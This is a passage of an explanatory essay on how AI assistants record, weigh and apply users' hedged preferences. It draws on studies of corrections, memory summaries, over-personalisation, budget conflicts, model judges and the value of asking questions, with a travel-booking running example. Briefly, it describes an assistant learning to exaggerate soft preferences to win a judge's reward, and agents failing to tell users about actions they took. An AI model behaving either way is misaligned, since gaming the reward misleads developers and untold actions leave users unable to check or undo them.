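A correction is a choice that the user makes after seeing what the assistant would do. Suppose the assistant proposes flight C and the user switches to B, which has an aisle seat and costs $30 more. An assistant that learns only from the difference between the flights will conclude both that the user likes the aisle and that they mind higher fares less than it thought. If the user adds "I need to stretch my leg", the second conclusion is no longer justified.

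Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, built a system for robots and cars that combines the two kinds of evidence. It keeps a weight θ for each feature, such as the distance to traffic cones. When a person steers the car and says something, a language model reads the words together with the change in the car's path, and produces three things for each feature: whether the words concern it, how far its weight should shift (μ), and how confident the model is in that shift. The system then updates each weight:

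new θ = θ + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] × ΔΦ + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] × μ

ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature. The variance σ² is small when the language model is confident. Λ is large when the words don't concern the feature, and a large Λ keeps the feature's weight almost fixed.

Suppose Λ is 1, the correction suggests raising a weight by 2, and the words suggest raising it by 4. With clear words (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 3.8, nearly all of it because of the words. With vague words (σ² = 10), it rises by 2.2, mostly because of the correction.

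The average error in the learned weights was 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with corrections alone in a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle. Using the words only to select which weights to update gave an error of 0.30. The improvement was smaller for a simulated robot arm, where the error fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

In those simulations, updating the weights from the language model's output alone worked about as well as also using the physical half of the update, though the model still saw the correction. But when 15 non-experts drove the simulator, the full system made significantly smaller errors than either half alone. The participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any one feature. They also found the full system easier to understand than learning from corrections alone, though not significantly easier to use.

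Different hedges should affect different outputs of the language model. "I slightly prefer the aisle" should produce a small shift with high confidence, while "I think I prefer the aisle" should produce a shift of ordinary size with low confidence. A system that lowers its confidence for both would let one expensive booking override the first user's clear statement. Abi Nader and colleagues did not test this.

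Their model also includes the effort of making a correction, which affects how an assistant should interpret silence. A user who accepts a window seat without comment has shown only that getting an aisle seat was not worth the trouble of changing the booking. If the assistant counts its own uncorrected bookings as the user's choices, ten default aisle seats will raise its estimate from 0.70 to 0.85 even though the user chose none of them.

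### Writing down what behaviour shows

An agent can record what it learns about a user's preferences as sentences instead of numerical weights. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that does this. CLIPR looks through sample tasks for differences that could matter to the user, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, asks about them, and writes a short list of rules. It then tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. If this rate drops unusually far below its average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose a revised rule. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

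In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose the preferred option in 84% of familiar kitchen tasks, compared with 70% for a method that kept the raw conversation and 61% for one that learned from every correction. On unfamiliar tasks, CLIPR scored 87% and the raw-conversation method scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. CLIPR's check on proposed revisions also helped against bad feedback, accepting only eight of 33 when a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers.

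The rules do not always keep the user's hedges. One user said they would prefer sweet and healthy options "when possible", and the resulting rule began "Always prioritize healthy food options". Checking a rule against past decisions won't reveal this error if the healthy option was available every time.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; published at EMNLP 2026) tested whether models can infer such sentences from behaviour alone. Each test showed a model three demonstrations of household tasks and then a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", in a new scene. The model had to work out which of 290 preferences applied. GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time when given written logs of the demonstrations, and 50% of the time without any demonstrations.

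The average hides a large difference between kinds of preference.

| Preference | With demonstrations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| How to handle and where to put things | 92% | 82% |
| What order to do things in | 78% | 19% |

Common sense was nearly enough for the first kind. An assistant can therefore seem to know its user well when it is mostly guessing what anyone would want, so a fair test has to include users with unusual tastes.

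Stating the preference before planning also improved the plans. GPT-5.5's plans differed from the correct ones by an average of 14 actions when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 7.5 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 5 when it was given the true preference. A travel assistant could write "pays up to about $40 for an aisle seat when alone" before it compares flights, and the user could correct the sentence. But the preferences in this benchmark are rules such as "store perishables in the fridge", so the results don't show whether models can infer a preference that has exceptions, or how much someone would pay to satisfy it.

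### When words and behaviour disagree

A user says "I mostly eat vegetarian", but the log shows vegetarian meals on five of the last 20 flights. Averaging the rate implied by "mostly" with the logged rate would give a figure that may be wrong under every plausible explanation of the mismatch.

| Explanation | Typical pattern in the log | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian meals were unavailable or cost more | vegetarian when easy to get, meat otherwise | keep the preference and estimate its strength |
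| The user misdescribed the habit | meat throughout, even with a free choice | lower the estimated frequency |
| The user has changed | meat until some date, vegetarian since | give old meals less weight |
| The user stated an aim | meat throughout, or a slow change | keep the aim as a target |

The Beta update cannot detect a change in preference, because it gives the same answer regardless of the order of the trips. One remedy is to give older trips less weight. Suppose each trip counts for 80% as much as the one after it, while what the user said keeps its full weight. If the six window seats came first and the six aisle seats last, the estimate is 0.73, and in the opposite order it is 0.54. The drawback is that two or three unusual trips in a row can look like a change in preference.

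CLIPR's check on new rules has the reverse problem. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, and the system is meant to correct mistakes in what it first learned. If a user chose the aisle 20 times and then switched to the window after a knee operation, a new window rule would fail on the 20 earlier decisions, and the system would reject it until there were as many new decisions as old ones. When a user explicitly states a change, such as "I prefer the window now", the system should check the new rule only against later trips.

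Misdescribed habits and unmet goals are harder to tell apart, since both can produce choices that contradict the stated preference. The user's wording sometimes helps. One CLIPR user, who was dieting but liked sweets, described trying "to stick to food that is healthy". An assistant that learned only from this person's snacks might infer a love of biscuits and offer more of them, which the person was trying to avoid. Phrases such as "try to", "I'm cutting down" and "I want to" are signs that the assistant should not count lapses against the preference. Without such a phrase, the assistant can ask whether the user is describing a habit or a goal.

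Sometimes a person's actions contradict their words because of a physical slip. One participant in the QuickLAP study told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. The system weighed the words as well as the steering, so it did not learn to prefer hitting obstacles. Someone booking a seat on a phone can make a similar slip by tapping the wrong one.

Prohibitions need a different policy. Only the user should be able to withdraw one, because wrongly dropping it can be much worse than wrongly keeping it. Suppose the user has said "never book me overnight" and the log contains one overnight flight, taken in an emergency. Scobee and Sastry's method would discard the ban. Keeping the ban might mean missing a cheap fare, but dropping it could put the user on a plane at 2 a.m.

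## How agents drop hedged preferences or turn them into rules

Even if the assistant classifies every clause of the travel request correctly, it can lose the hedges later. Most agents can't keep every past conversation in context, so they condense conversations into notes and read the notes when needed. The notes may shorten "I usually take an aisle seat" to "takes an aisle seat", which the assistant may then treat as a rule, or they may leave out the preference altogether.

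### Losing the hedge in memory

Some memory products make tentative remarks sound certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations and store them. Both products rewrote a tentative remark about a colleague's role as fact in all ten tests, while a store that kept the original words never did.

The rewording matters because agents respond to hedges that remain in their notes. Kwon gave five models notes about the colleague and asked them to approve or refuse requests that depended on the role. When the note stated the role flatly, every model approved 81% of the requests. When the note included "probably", approval rates ranged from 0% to 40%. Adding that the claim came from a user made a large difference to only one model. An assistant would therefore probably stay open to new evidence if its note said "thinks they prefer the aisle",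 but not if it said "prefers the aisle".

"Usually" is part of the user's claim, not a sign of doubt about it, so tests of whether notes keep conditions are also relevant. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave four memory systems short essays containing rules such as "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". A system that stores only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" will give the wrong answer when asked whether he would draw one after meditating. Most errors on these rules arose when the systems summarised the essays. In one case, the notes kept a man's hobby and mentioned his motivation, but left out that he needed a motivation of at least 8 out of 10 to start. A stronger model inside the memory system did not help on most tasks.

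Storing each conversation word for word avoided this loss, but it made related facts from different conversations harder to find. A travel assistant could have the same trouble if the user mentioned aisle seats in March, scenic routes in May and their daughter in July.

The harder half of the test has a flaw in how it scores hedged answers. There, Garg and colleagues spread each rule over three sentences and banned phrases such as "only if". The linking sentence used softer wording, such as "it's usually in those moments that", but the expected answer still followed the strict rule. They counted "Probably — but not guaranteed" as a reasoning error when a stored note said that Marek is "usually ready" to give a carved coin to friends of seven years. That answer is a fair reading of "usually", so some of the recorded errors may be cases where the agent kept the hedge.

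*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether a note's format protects its qualifier. Kwon wrote two versions of each of 60 claims. Both gave the same source and degree of certainty, one in labelled fields ("SOURCE", "CERTAINTY") and the other in brackets after the claim. A model then had to shorten eight notes, one of them the test claim, to a total of 25 or 12 words. A second model saw only the shortened notes and judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, as a qualified claim or not at all.

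| Where the qualifier was | Still qualified, Haiku 4.5 | Still qualified, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled field | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |

The advantage was spread across many claims. On Haiku, the labelled field did better for 37 claims and worse for two, and on Sonnet it did better for 30 and worse for eight. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing them, and found a difference of 15.6 points on Haiku.

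With the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 45% of the claims with labelled fields and turned 11% into bare facts. It dropped 52% of the claims with brackets and turned 28% into bare facts. With a limit this tight, an assistant would be more likely to drop a preference than to turn it into a rule.

In further tests, the label itself raised both models' scores by 10 to 13 points, but lengthening the note didn't help. As far as Kwon could tell, stating the qualifier in full sentences worked about as well as the labelled format. The labelled format did worst when sources disagreed, because it had only one field for the source. A travel assistant should therefore have separate fields for what a user says and does, since someone might say "usually the aisle" but mostly sit by the window.

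Kwon's claims were all factual, with qualifiers such as "rumour" or "unverified", so the idea that labelled fields would also protect "usually" or "if possible" is an inference. A model that shortens notes may treat all such words as dispensable, or it may treat "usually" as part of the content and keep it more often than "reportedly". The effect was also small when the models had more room, and an assistant storing four preferences has no reason to fit them into 25 words.

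Fields also let an ordinary program reject a record if the user's sentence contains "usually" and the frequency field is empty. This check doesn't depend on how a model shortens text. Kwon describes a similar check, which rejects a record that marks a claim as certain when the source hedged it.

An agent can also lose track of who expressed a preference when it writes notes. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source justified, for example by recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. If a travel assistant once proposed an aisle seat and the user never replied, a later note could read "wants an aisle seat".

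A short instruction prevented most of these errors. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep a particular claim but didn't mention its source, the notes overstated its authority in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims as before.

### Applying preferences that do not belong

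An accurately stored preference can still do harm if the assistant applies it to the wrong task. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents RPEval, a benchmark in which each stored preference has one correct use for the current request. Depending on the request, the model should ignore the preference, let it support the answer without being required, or let it dominate. For example, if someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, the model should not suggest fast tracks.

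The table shows how often people and models chose the correct use when there was a single preference to judge.

| Correct use | People | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 86% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Support | 100% | 84% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Dominate | 98% | 24% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

GPT-4.1 recognised nearly all the preferences that should dominate the answer but only a third of those that should merely support it, and "support" is the label closest to a soft preference. These scores don't show which wrong label it chose. In their written answers, the models rarely ignored a relevant preference. Their common errors were limiting suggestions to the stored preference and adding a kind of suggestion that the user didn't need.

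Feng and colleagues say language models apply irrelevant preferences because they tend to reuse words already in their context. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, an irrelevant stored preference made words such as "lively" and "reunion" more probable and pushed the answer towards a party. They also suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences because they pay closer attention to the context. The table gives this idea little support because, although GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, the smallest model did worst of all.

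The proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model infer from the wording of a request how to use a preference. For each possible use, the model imagines how the user would have phrased the request. It ranks the uses by how well that phrasing matches what the user wrote and by how plausible each use is for this user, then picks the one with the best combined rank. Suppose a user who prefers aisle seats writes, "Find two seats together for me and my daughter." Someone who wanted an aisle seat above all would probably have mentioned it, so the aisle preference should at most support the choice.

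When the prompt contained several preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share of preferences that models handled correctly from 40% to 52%. It got every preference in a request right 24% of the time, compared with 7% for the best simple prompt. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 83%.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) locates the error more precisely by separating knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to apply it, and writing an answer that follows the decision. On the BenchPreS benchmark, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when its only task was to label them, but it used many of the same preferences when it had to write an answer. A judge model scored this leakage at 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

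The models still had the information they needed. A simple classifier could read from a model's internal activations whether a preference applied, even when the prompt asked for an answer. Jang and colleagues then asked four models to state their decisions before answering, on three datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, models more often followed a wrong decision than disregarded a right one.

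To find out what distorted the decisions, they measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying each preference:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

The prompts differed only in what the model would have to do after deciding. When the next task was to write an answer, s rose in all 12 combinations, even though the model had not yet written anything. It barely changed or fell when the next task was to output a fixed phrase.

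For Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, the average rise was about 3, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 20. This would raise a 10% probability of applying a preference to 69%. The model remained about as good at ranking suitable preferences above unsuitable ones, but its threshold for applying them was much lower.

Attraction to words in the context can't explain this shift on its own, because the same preferences appeared in every version of the prompt, but it may add to the problem. The two groups also got different results when models only had to label preferences. The models Feng and colleagues tested correctly ignored at most 38% of irrelevant preferences, while those Jang and colleagues tested rejected 66% to 81% on translated items from the same benchmark. Jang and colleagues used mostly newer models and a simpler choice between two labels, which may account for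 the difference.

If having to write an answer distorts the decision, the assistant can decide first in a separate call and pass the decision to the call that writes the answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B on BenchPreS. Fulfilment measures how well the answers reflected suitable preferences, and leakage measures how much they reflected unsuitable ones, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

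| Method | Fulfilment | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 8.23 | 9.44 |
| Decide and answer in one call | 6.81 | 1.83 |
| Decide in a separate call, then answer | 8.22 | 1.06 |

Deciding and answering in one call reduced leakage but also led to suitable preferences being left out. Gemma applied only 64% of them, compared with 88% when it only had to label them. The separate call avoided this trade-off here, but it was less successful when Ministral 3 14B had to infer preferences from earlier conversations. In that case, leakage was 7.31 with direct answers, 5.21 with one call and 6.22 with separate calls.

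Jang and colleagues also estimated the average shift in s on a separate set of examples and subtracted it before the model made a decision. This raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B rejected on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%. The correction requires access to the model's probabilities, which a designer who uses a commercial model may not have. It can also make the model reject suitable preferences. On one dataset, the share of suitable preferences that Ministral 3 14B applied fell from 89% to 84%.

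These results don't show whether models give a suitable preference the right weight, because Jang and colleagues combined "support" and "dominate" into a single "apply" label. An assistant could correctly decide that the aisle preference applies to a flight and then pay $120 for the seat. A designer could have the separate call also return a limit, such as "apply, up to $40", but nobody in these studies tested that.

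### Breaking a budget for an "if possible"

A hard limit should normally take priority over a wish that the user qualified with "if possible". *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested this with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In 134 scenarios, the user first asked for a trip within a budget and then added a wish, such as visiting a certain type of restaurant a given number of times "if possible". The budgets were too low to satisfy both the wish and the other requirements.

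GPT-4o's plans went over budget in 79 of the 134 scenarios (59%) and Llama's in 83 (61.9%). Oh and colleagues conclude that the models often sacrificed the budget to satisfy the "if possible" wish. But the same models often went over budget without such a wish, so these figures alone don't show that the wish was the cause.

| Situation | GPT-4o over budget | Llama 3.1 70B over budget |
|---|---|---|
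| All requirements given at once | 48% | 56% |
| Budget first, another requirement later | 53% | 55% |
| Budget first, conflicting "if possible" wish later | 59% | 62% |

The first two rows come from a different set of 120 trips, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the wish may account for only six or seven points of the failures. To measure its effect, Oh and colleagues would have needed to run the same 134 trips without it. Their results show that these models were bad at keeping to a budget, but are weak evidence that the models ranked the wish above the budget.

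Newer models seem much better at keeping to a budget. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on planning trips whose requirements changed over several turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on budgets in its valid plans. But Trip+ does not include cases where a budget conflicts with an "if possible" wish, so it can't show whether newer models choose correctly between them.

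*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records strength more finely, with each traveller's preferences set at four levels ("must", "prefer", "avoid" and "reject"). The agent has to infer the levels from conversation and plan a trip for the whole group. Fewer than 12% of any model's plans passed all the basic checks on transport, lodging, schedules and costs, so most plans failed before the balance between preferences could matter.

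The scoring also makes strong preferences negotiable. A plan gains or loses two points for a strong preference and one for a weak preference, so satisfying two "prefer" items makes up for violating a "reject". If "never book me overnight" were a "reject", an overnight flight with a preferred aisle seat and vegetarian meal would net zero points on those three preferences. An agent trained to maximise this score could learn to break prohibitions when doing so satisfies enough weak preferences.

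A conventional program is the safer way to enforce a hard limit, as in the tests by Goel and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues cite a pass rate above 97% for symbolic methods on the original TravelPlanner, the benchmark from which Oh and colleagues took their trips. If a program removes every plan over budget before the model considers restaurants, the model cannot break the limit to satisfy an "if possible" preference.

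### Neglecting soft preferences

An assistant can meet every hard constraint and still plan a trip that the user dislikes. In Trip+, 15 of the 18 models scored lower on soft preferences than on hard constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.90 on hard constraints and 0.64 on soft preferences, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and 0.59.

The two scores use different rules, so the gap between them within one model is hard to interpret. Comparing models is more informative. Scores for hard constraints ranged from 0.46 to 0.90, while scores for soft preferences stayed between 0.57 and 0.66. The models that were much better at meeting explicit requirements were hardly any better at making a trip suit the traveller.

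Pace was the clearest problem. In 99% of Gemini's valid plans, the schedule was too dense, the connections were too tight or there was too little rest for the traveller. Each activity can look reasonable by itself, as in the plan with four museums in three days. Trip+ takes its soft preferences from traveller profiles, not from sentences with "usually" or "ideally". A user who says "ideally nothing before ten" may have a better chance of getting a late start than one whose profile lists a relaxed pace.

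Jang and colleagues regard over-personalisation as the more serious error because applying a preference where it isn't wanted can reveal private information to the wrong audience, while missing one only makes an answer less helpful. That is a good reason for an assistant to be cautious when it writes to other people. When it books seats, how much a mistake matters depends on how strong the preference is.

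In the earlier example of ten flights with aisle surcharges from $0 to $120, an assistant that treats the preference as a rule buys the aisle seat on all ten, while one that drops the preference always books the window.

| What an aisle seat is worth to the user | Loss if the assistant always buys the aisle | Loss if it always books the window |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $205 | $65 |
| $40 | $135 | $195 |

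The middle column shows how much more the user pays for aisle seats than they are worth to the user. The last column shows the value of the aisle seats the user missed that were worth buying, minus their surcharges. Treating the preference as a rule costs the first user about three times as much as forgetting it, but forgetting it costs the second user more. So if a designer reduces over-personalisation by making the assistant more reluctant to use any preference, some users will be worse off, mainly those who care most.

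The overspending is also easier to notice. A $120 surcharge appears on the receipt, but the user has to remember what they asked for to realize that the assistant passed up a $10 aisle seat. An assistant that learns only from complaints may therefore receive more feedback about overspending than about ignored preferences.

### Judges that miss the error

Developers increasingly use language models to score assistants' answers, and can use the scores to choose or train models. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these model judges notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. Each of its 403 scenarios has a long conversation, a correct answer and an answer with one deliberate error. The judge saw one answer at a time and decided whether it used the user's information correctly, too little or too much.

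In 47 scenarios, the wrong answer treated a soft preference as the main criterion. For example, a user with severe social anxiety needed private, one-to-one sessions and had once added that she preferred female practitioners "if possible". When she urgently needed a dermatologist, the wrong answer put the practitioner's sex "front and center". The table compares how often four judges noticed this and other errors, and how often they wrongly objected to a correct answer.

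| Judge | Soft preference made the main criterion | Relevant preference given too little weight | Relevant preference left out completely | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 93.2% | 63.6% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 27.7% | 86.4% | 50.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.5% | 93.2% | 65.9% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.6% | 63.6% | 15.9% | 2.5% |

For errors in the first two columns, a judge got credit for objecting to either too much or too little personalisation, so the low scores in the first column mean that the judges mostly saw nothing wrong. The high scores in the second may partly reflect how odd those answers looked. In one, the assistant acknowledged that the user had to collect her daughter by 5:30 and then suggested using the time to do several tasks in parallel. Judges caught about 71% of these errors even without seeing the earlier conversation.

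Suppose a developer trains an assistant with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and gives an answer one point if the judge accepts it and none if the judge rejects it. A correct answer scores 0.89 on average, using the judge's overall false-alarm rate. An answer that gives a soft preference too much weight scores 0.75, and one that gives it too little scores 0.07. An assistant that is unsure how much the user cares would score higher by exaggerating the preference, so it would learn to treat "if possible" as "must", which the developer never intended. Liu and colleagues trained no models this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

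The judges were also poor at recognising when an assistant used a preference too little. On 100 scenarios, two human annotators each caught 94.4% of the cases where an assistant omitted or contradicted applicable information, while the best of the four judge models caught 63.9%. Across the whole benchmark, the judges labelled 26.6% of such cases as using the user's information *too much*. A developer who acted on that label would make the assistant use the information even less.

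The human annotators caught only 56% of the answers that used irrelevant or unsupported information about the user, fewer than Kimi K2.5 did. Some of these cases may be matters of taste, and a developer can't assume human ratings will settle them.

Highlighting the relevant part of the conversation for the judges helped only slightly, so finding it was not their main difficulty. Asking them to reason in a more structured way changed how often they objected, but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

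When judges saw the correct and incorrect answers side by side, they chose the correct one 89% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in only 63% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. Training on comparisons should therefore give a clearer signal than training on individual scores. However, comparison works only if one of the answers is right, and real answers differ in more ways than these matched pairs.

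These weaknesses are reason for some caution about the other studies that used models as judges. Feng and colleagues' judge agreed closely with two human annotators. Jang and colleagues had theirs check each answer for a list of specific preferences, which is easier than judging whether the answer weighted each one correctly.

Developers can evaluate much of an assistant's booking behavior without a language model. If the record says that an aisle seat is worth about $40 to the user, a program can flag every aisle seat the assistant booked for more than that and every cheaper one it passed up. A developer who still wants a model to judge bookings can first show it two for this user, one with an aisle seat for $120 and one with a window seat when the aisle cost $10. If the judge objects only to the second, training on its scores will probably teach the assistant to overspend.

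## Deciding whether to ask or act

An assistant that doesn't know how much a user values an aisle seat can ask, but if it asks about every seat, meal and fare, it saves the user little effort. It therefore needs a way to tell which answers would improve its choice enough to justify interrupting the user.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the user "usually" takes an aisle seat, and one on this flight costs $60 extra. From earlier bookings, the assistant estimates a 40% chance that the seat is worth $100 to the user and a 60% chance that it is worth $20. The table shows what the user gains or loses in each case.

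| | Worth $100 (40%) | Worth $20 (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the seat | +$40 | −$40 | −$8 |
| Skip it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Find out first, then choose | +$40 | $0 | +$16 |

If the assistant has to decide now, it should skip the seat. If it could find out first, it would buy the seat only for a user who values it at $100, for an average gain of 0.4 × $40 = $16. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning the answer instead of before, which here is $16 − $0. In general,

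value of information = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

The assistant should ask when this value is greater than the value of the user's time and attention that the question would take. In this example, it should ask if that time and attention is worth less than $16.

That figure holds only if the user's answer is always right, but travellers often don't know what they want until they see the options. If the answer is right 80% of the time, the question is worth only $8, and at 60% it is worth nothing. Asking about this seat at this price is therefore safer than asking about aisle seats in general.

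### Why vagueness alone is no reason to ask

The next table keeps the same estimates about the user and changes the surcharge.

| Surcharge | Best action without asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | buy | $0 |
| $40 | buy | $12 |
| $60 | skip | $16 |
| $90 | skip | $4 |
| $120 | skip | $0 |

If the seat is worth between $20 and $100 to the user, the agent should buy it at $15 and decline it at $120. Asking wouldn't help in either case because no answer would change the decision.

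The assistant is equally unsure about the user in every row, so the vagueness of "usually" is a reason to ask only if its plausible readings lead to different actions. Asking what percentage "usually" means would probably not help at any of these prices, because a frequency doesn't show how much the user would pay.

The cost of asking a question includes the cost of delay. If there is a 10% chance that the fare will rise by $50 before the user replies, waiting adds an expected $5. Under Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models, Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but the guidelines also list asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault. A designer can set a more definite test by comparing the value of a question with its cost.

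### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Assistants have used this kind of reasoning since at least 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a Microsoft program called LookOut. The program read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

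Horvitz derived the thresholds from the value of each possible outcome. Let G be what the user gains if the program acts and they wanted it to, and L what they lose if it acts and they didn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is above

p* = L / (L + G)

For the $60 seat, G and L are both $40, so p* is 50%. If the assistant can also ask, there are two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a question costs the user $3. Asking is better than doing nothing if 40p > 3, and acting is better than asking if 40(1 − p) < 3. The assistant should therefore skip the seat if p is below 7.5%, buy it if p is above 92.5%, and ask in between. If the question costs $15, the range for asking shrinks to 37.5% to 62.5%, and at $20 it disappears.

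The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz gives the example of someone concentrating on another task. An unwanted action is more disruptive for that person, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

Horvitz also recommends that a program do only part of a task when that is all it can get right. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A travel assistant could similarly book the flight and leave the seat choice for later, if aisle seats are unlikely to sell out.

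### When a wrong guess is dangerous

A user who says "I mostly avoid peanuts" is probably expressing a taste, but might have an allergy. Suppose the assistant estimates a 5% chance of an allergy, and the airline that doesn't serve peanuts costs $80 more than the one that does. If a serious reaction counts as a loss of $10,000, the cheaper flight has an expected loss of $500, so an assistant that doesn't ask should pay the extra $80. If it asks first, it pays the $80 only for a user with an allergy, or $4 on average. Asking is therefore worth $76, nearly five times as much as the question about the seat, even though the assistant is already 95% sure the user has no allergy.

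The $10,000 figure is invented, but the result hardly depends on it. Raising it to $1 million leaves the value of asking at $76, because the assistant would avoid the risk anyway and asking only saves the user the extra fare.

High stakes don't always make a question valuable. If the assistant is choosing between two free meals on a flight and one reliably contains no peanuts, it can order that one without asking. The user loses at most a slightly nicer lunch, so for this meal alone, asking is worth only a few dollars.

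In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how stakes affect an assistant's questions. Language models received a reward of 1 for correctly guessing an animal or 10 for correctly diagnosing a patient. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident in a wrong answer after nine questions. A rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have accepted that answer, but an agent that calculated the value of further questions continued and reached the right one after 13. In the animal example, the agent stopped after eight questions, while the confidence rule continued to 17 without changing its guess.

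The averages for the animal game are less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 4.2 questions when it calculated the value of asking and 11.3 with the 90% rule, but GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 and 8.5. The two examples therefore illustrate the method's purpose more than they show that it works reliably.

### When the user can undo the action

If the user can easily reverse a wrong guess, the assistant may do better to act first. Suppose the $60 seat is fully refundable and remains available, and that either answering a question or changing the booking takes effort the user values at $3.

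| What the assistant does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits for the answer | $16 − $3 = $13.00 |
| Buys the aisle seat and tells the user how to return it | $16 − 0.6 × $3 = $14.20 |
| Books a window seat and tells the user how to switch | $16 − 0.4 × $3 = $14.80 |

Asking ranks last because every user has to answer, while only users who disagree with the assistant's choice have to correct it. This ranking depends on users reading the assistant's message. If they miss one message in four, the gain falls to $11.10 for booking the window seat and $8.65 for buying the aisle seat. An assistant that asks and waits still gains $13, as long as the user eventually replies and the seat is still available.

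Current agents can't be relied on to send that message. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests with requests that could refer to more than one record. In one condition, four of the 13 agents acted more often when the user could undo the action, by 21 to 44 percentage points. But in another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A designer who wants an agent to act first should have an ordinary program send the message.

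*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four types by how hard they are to undo. In the travel example, searching for flights leaves nothing to undo, a free seat selection can be reversed exactly, cancelling a ticket may involve a fee, and a flight already taken can't be undone. A better language model can't make an action easier to undo after the assistant has taken it, but a designer can give the assistant tools that allow reversal or have it postpone irreversible steps. For example, an assistant that can hold a fare for a day can use that time to ask about the seat.

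Postponing irreversible actions matters most early in a task because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, taking one early limits the corrections available later. If the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for a flight that lands at midnight, choosing a different hotel or train afterward won't change the arrival time.

A designer could require the assistant to ask before doing anything that is hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) presents a program that sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility and by default asks the user before any action in three of them. Such a rule is easy to check and doesn't require probabilities. But it would also make the assistant ask before buying a non-refundable $2 seat, and the program's developers say that checking reversibility should not replace assessing how severe the harm could be.

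Users seem to care about reversibility too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that high stakes alone did not lead them to want confirmation. They wanted it about as much for the task presented as the most important as for the low-stakes tasks, but more for a task in which the agent committed to something outside the conversation. The tasks also differed in other ways, including who could see the result, so the study can't show that irreversibility was the cause.

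### When the answer applies to later trips

The answer to a question can improve later bookings as well as the current one. Across the ten flights with aisle surcharges from $0 to $120, and with the same 40% and 60% estimates, the answer would change the best choice on only three. It is worth $6 on the flight with a $30 surcharge, $15 at $45 and $4 at $90, or $25 in total. If a question costs $5 and the flight with the $90 surcharge comes first, an assistant that considers only that flight won't ask. One that counts all ten will ask, if it stores the answer and the user's preference doesn't change.

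Questions about lasting preferences have an advantage because the assistant can reuse the answers. "Is an aisle seat worth about $50 to you when you fly alone?" is harder to answer than "Do you want this seat?", but the answer can guide later bookings. The assistant could ask about the current seat first and then ask whether the same applies to future trips.

### How REVOIR decides

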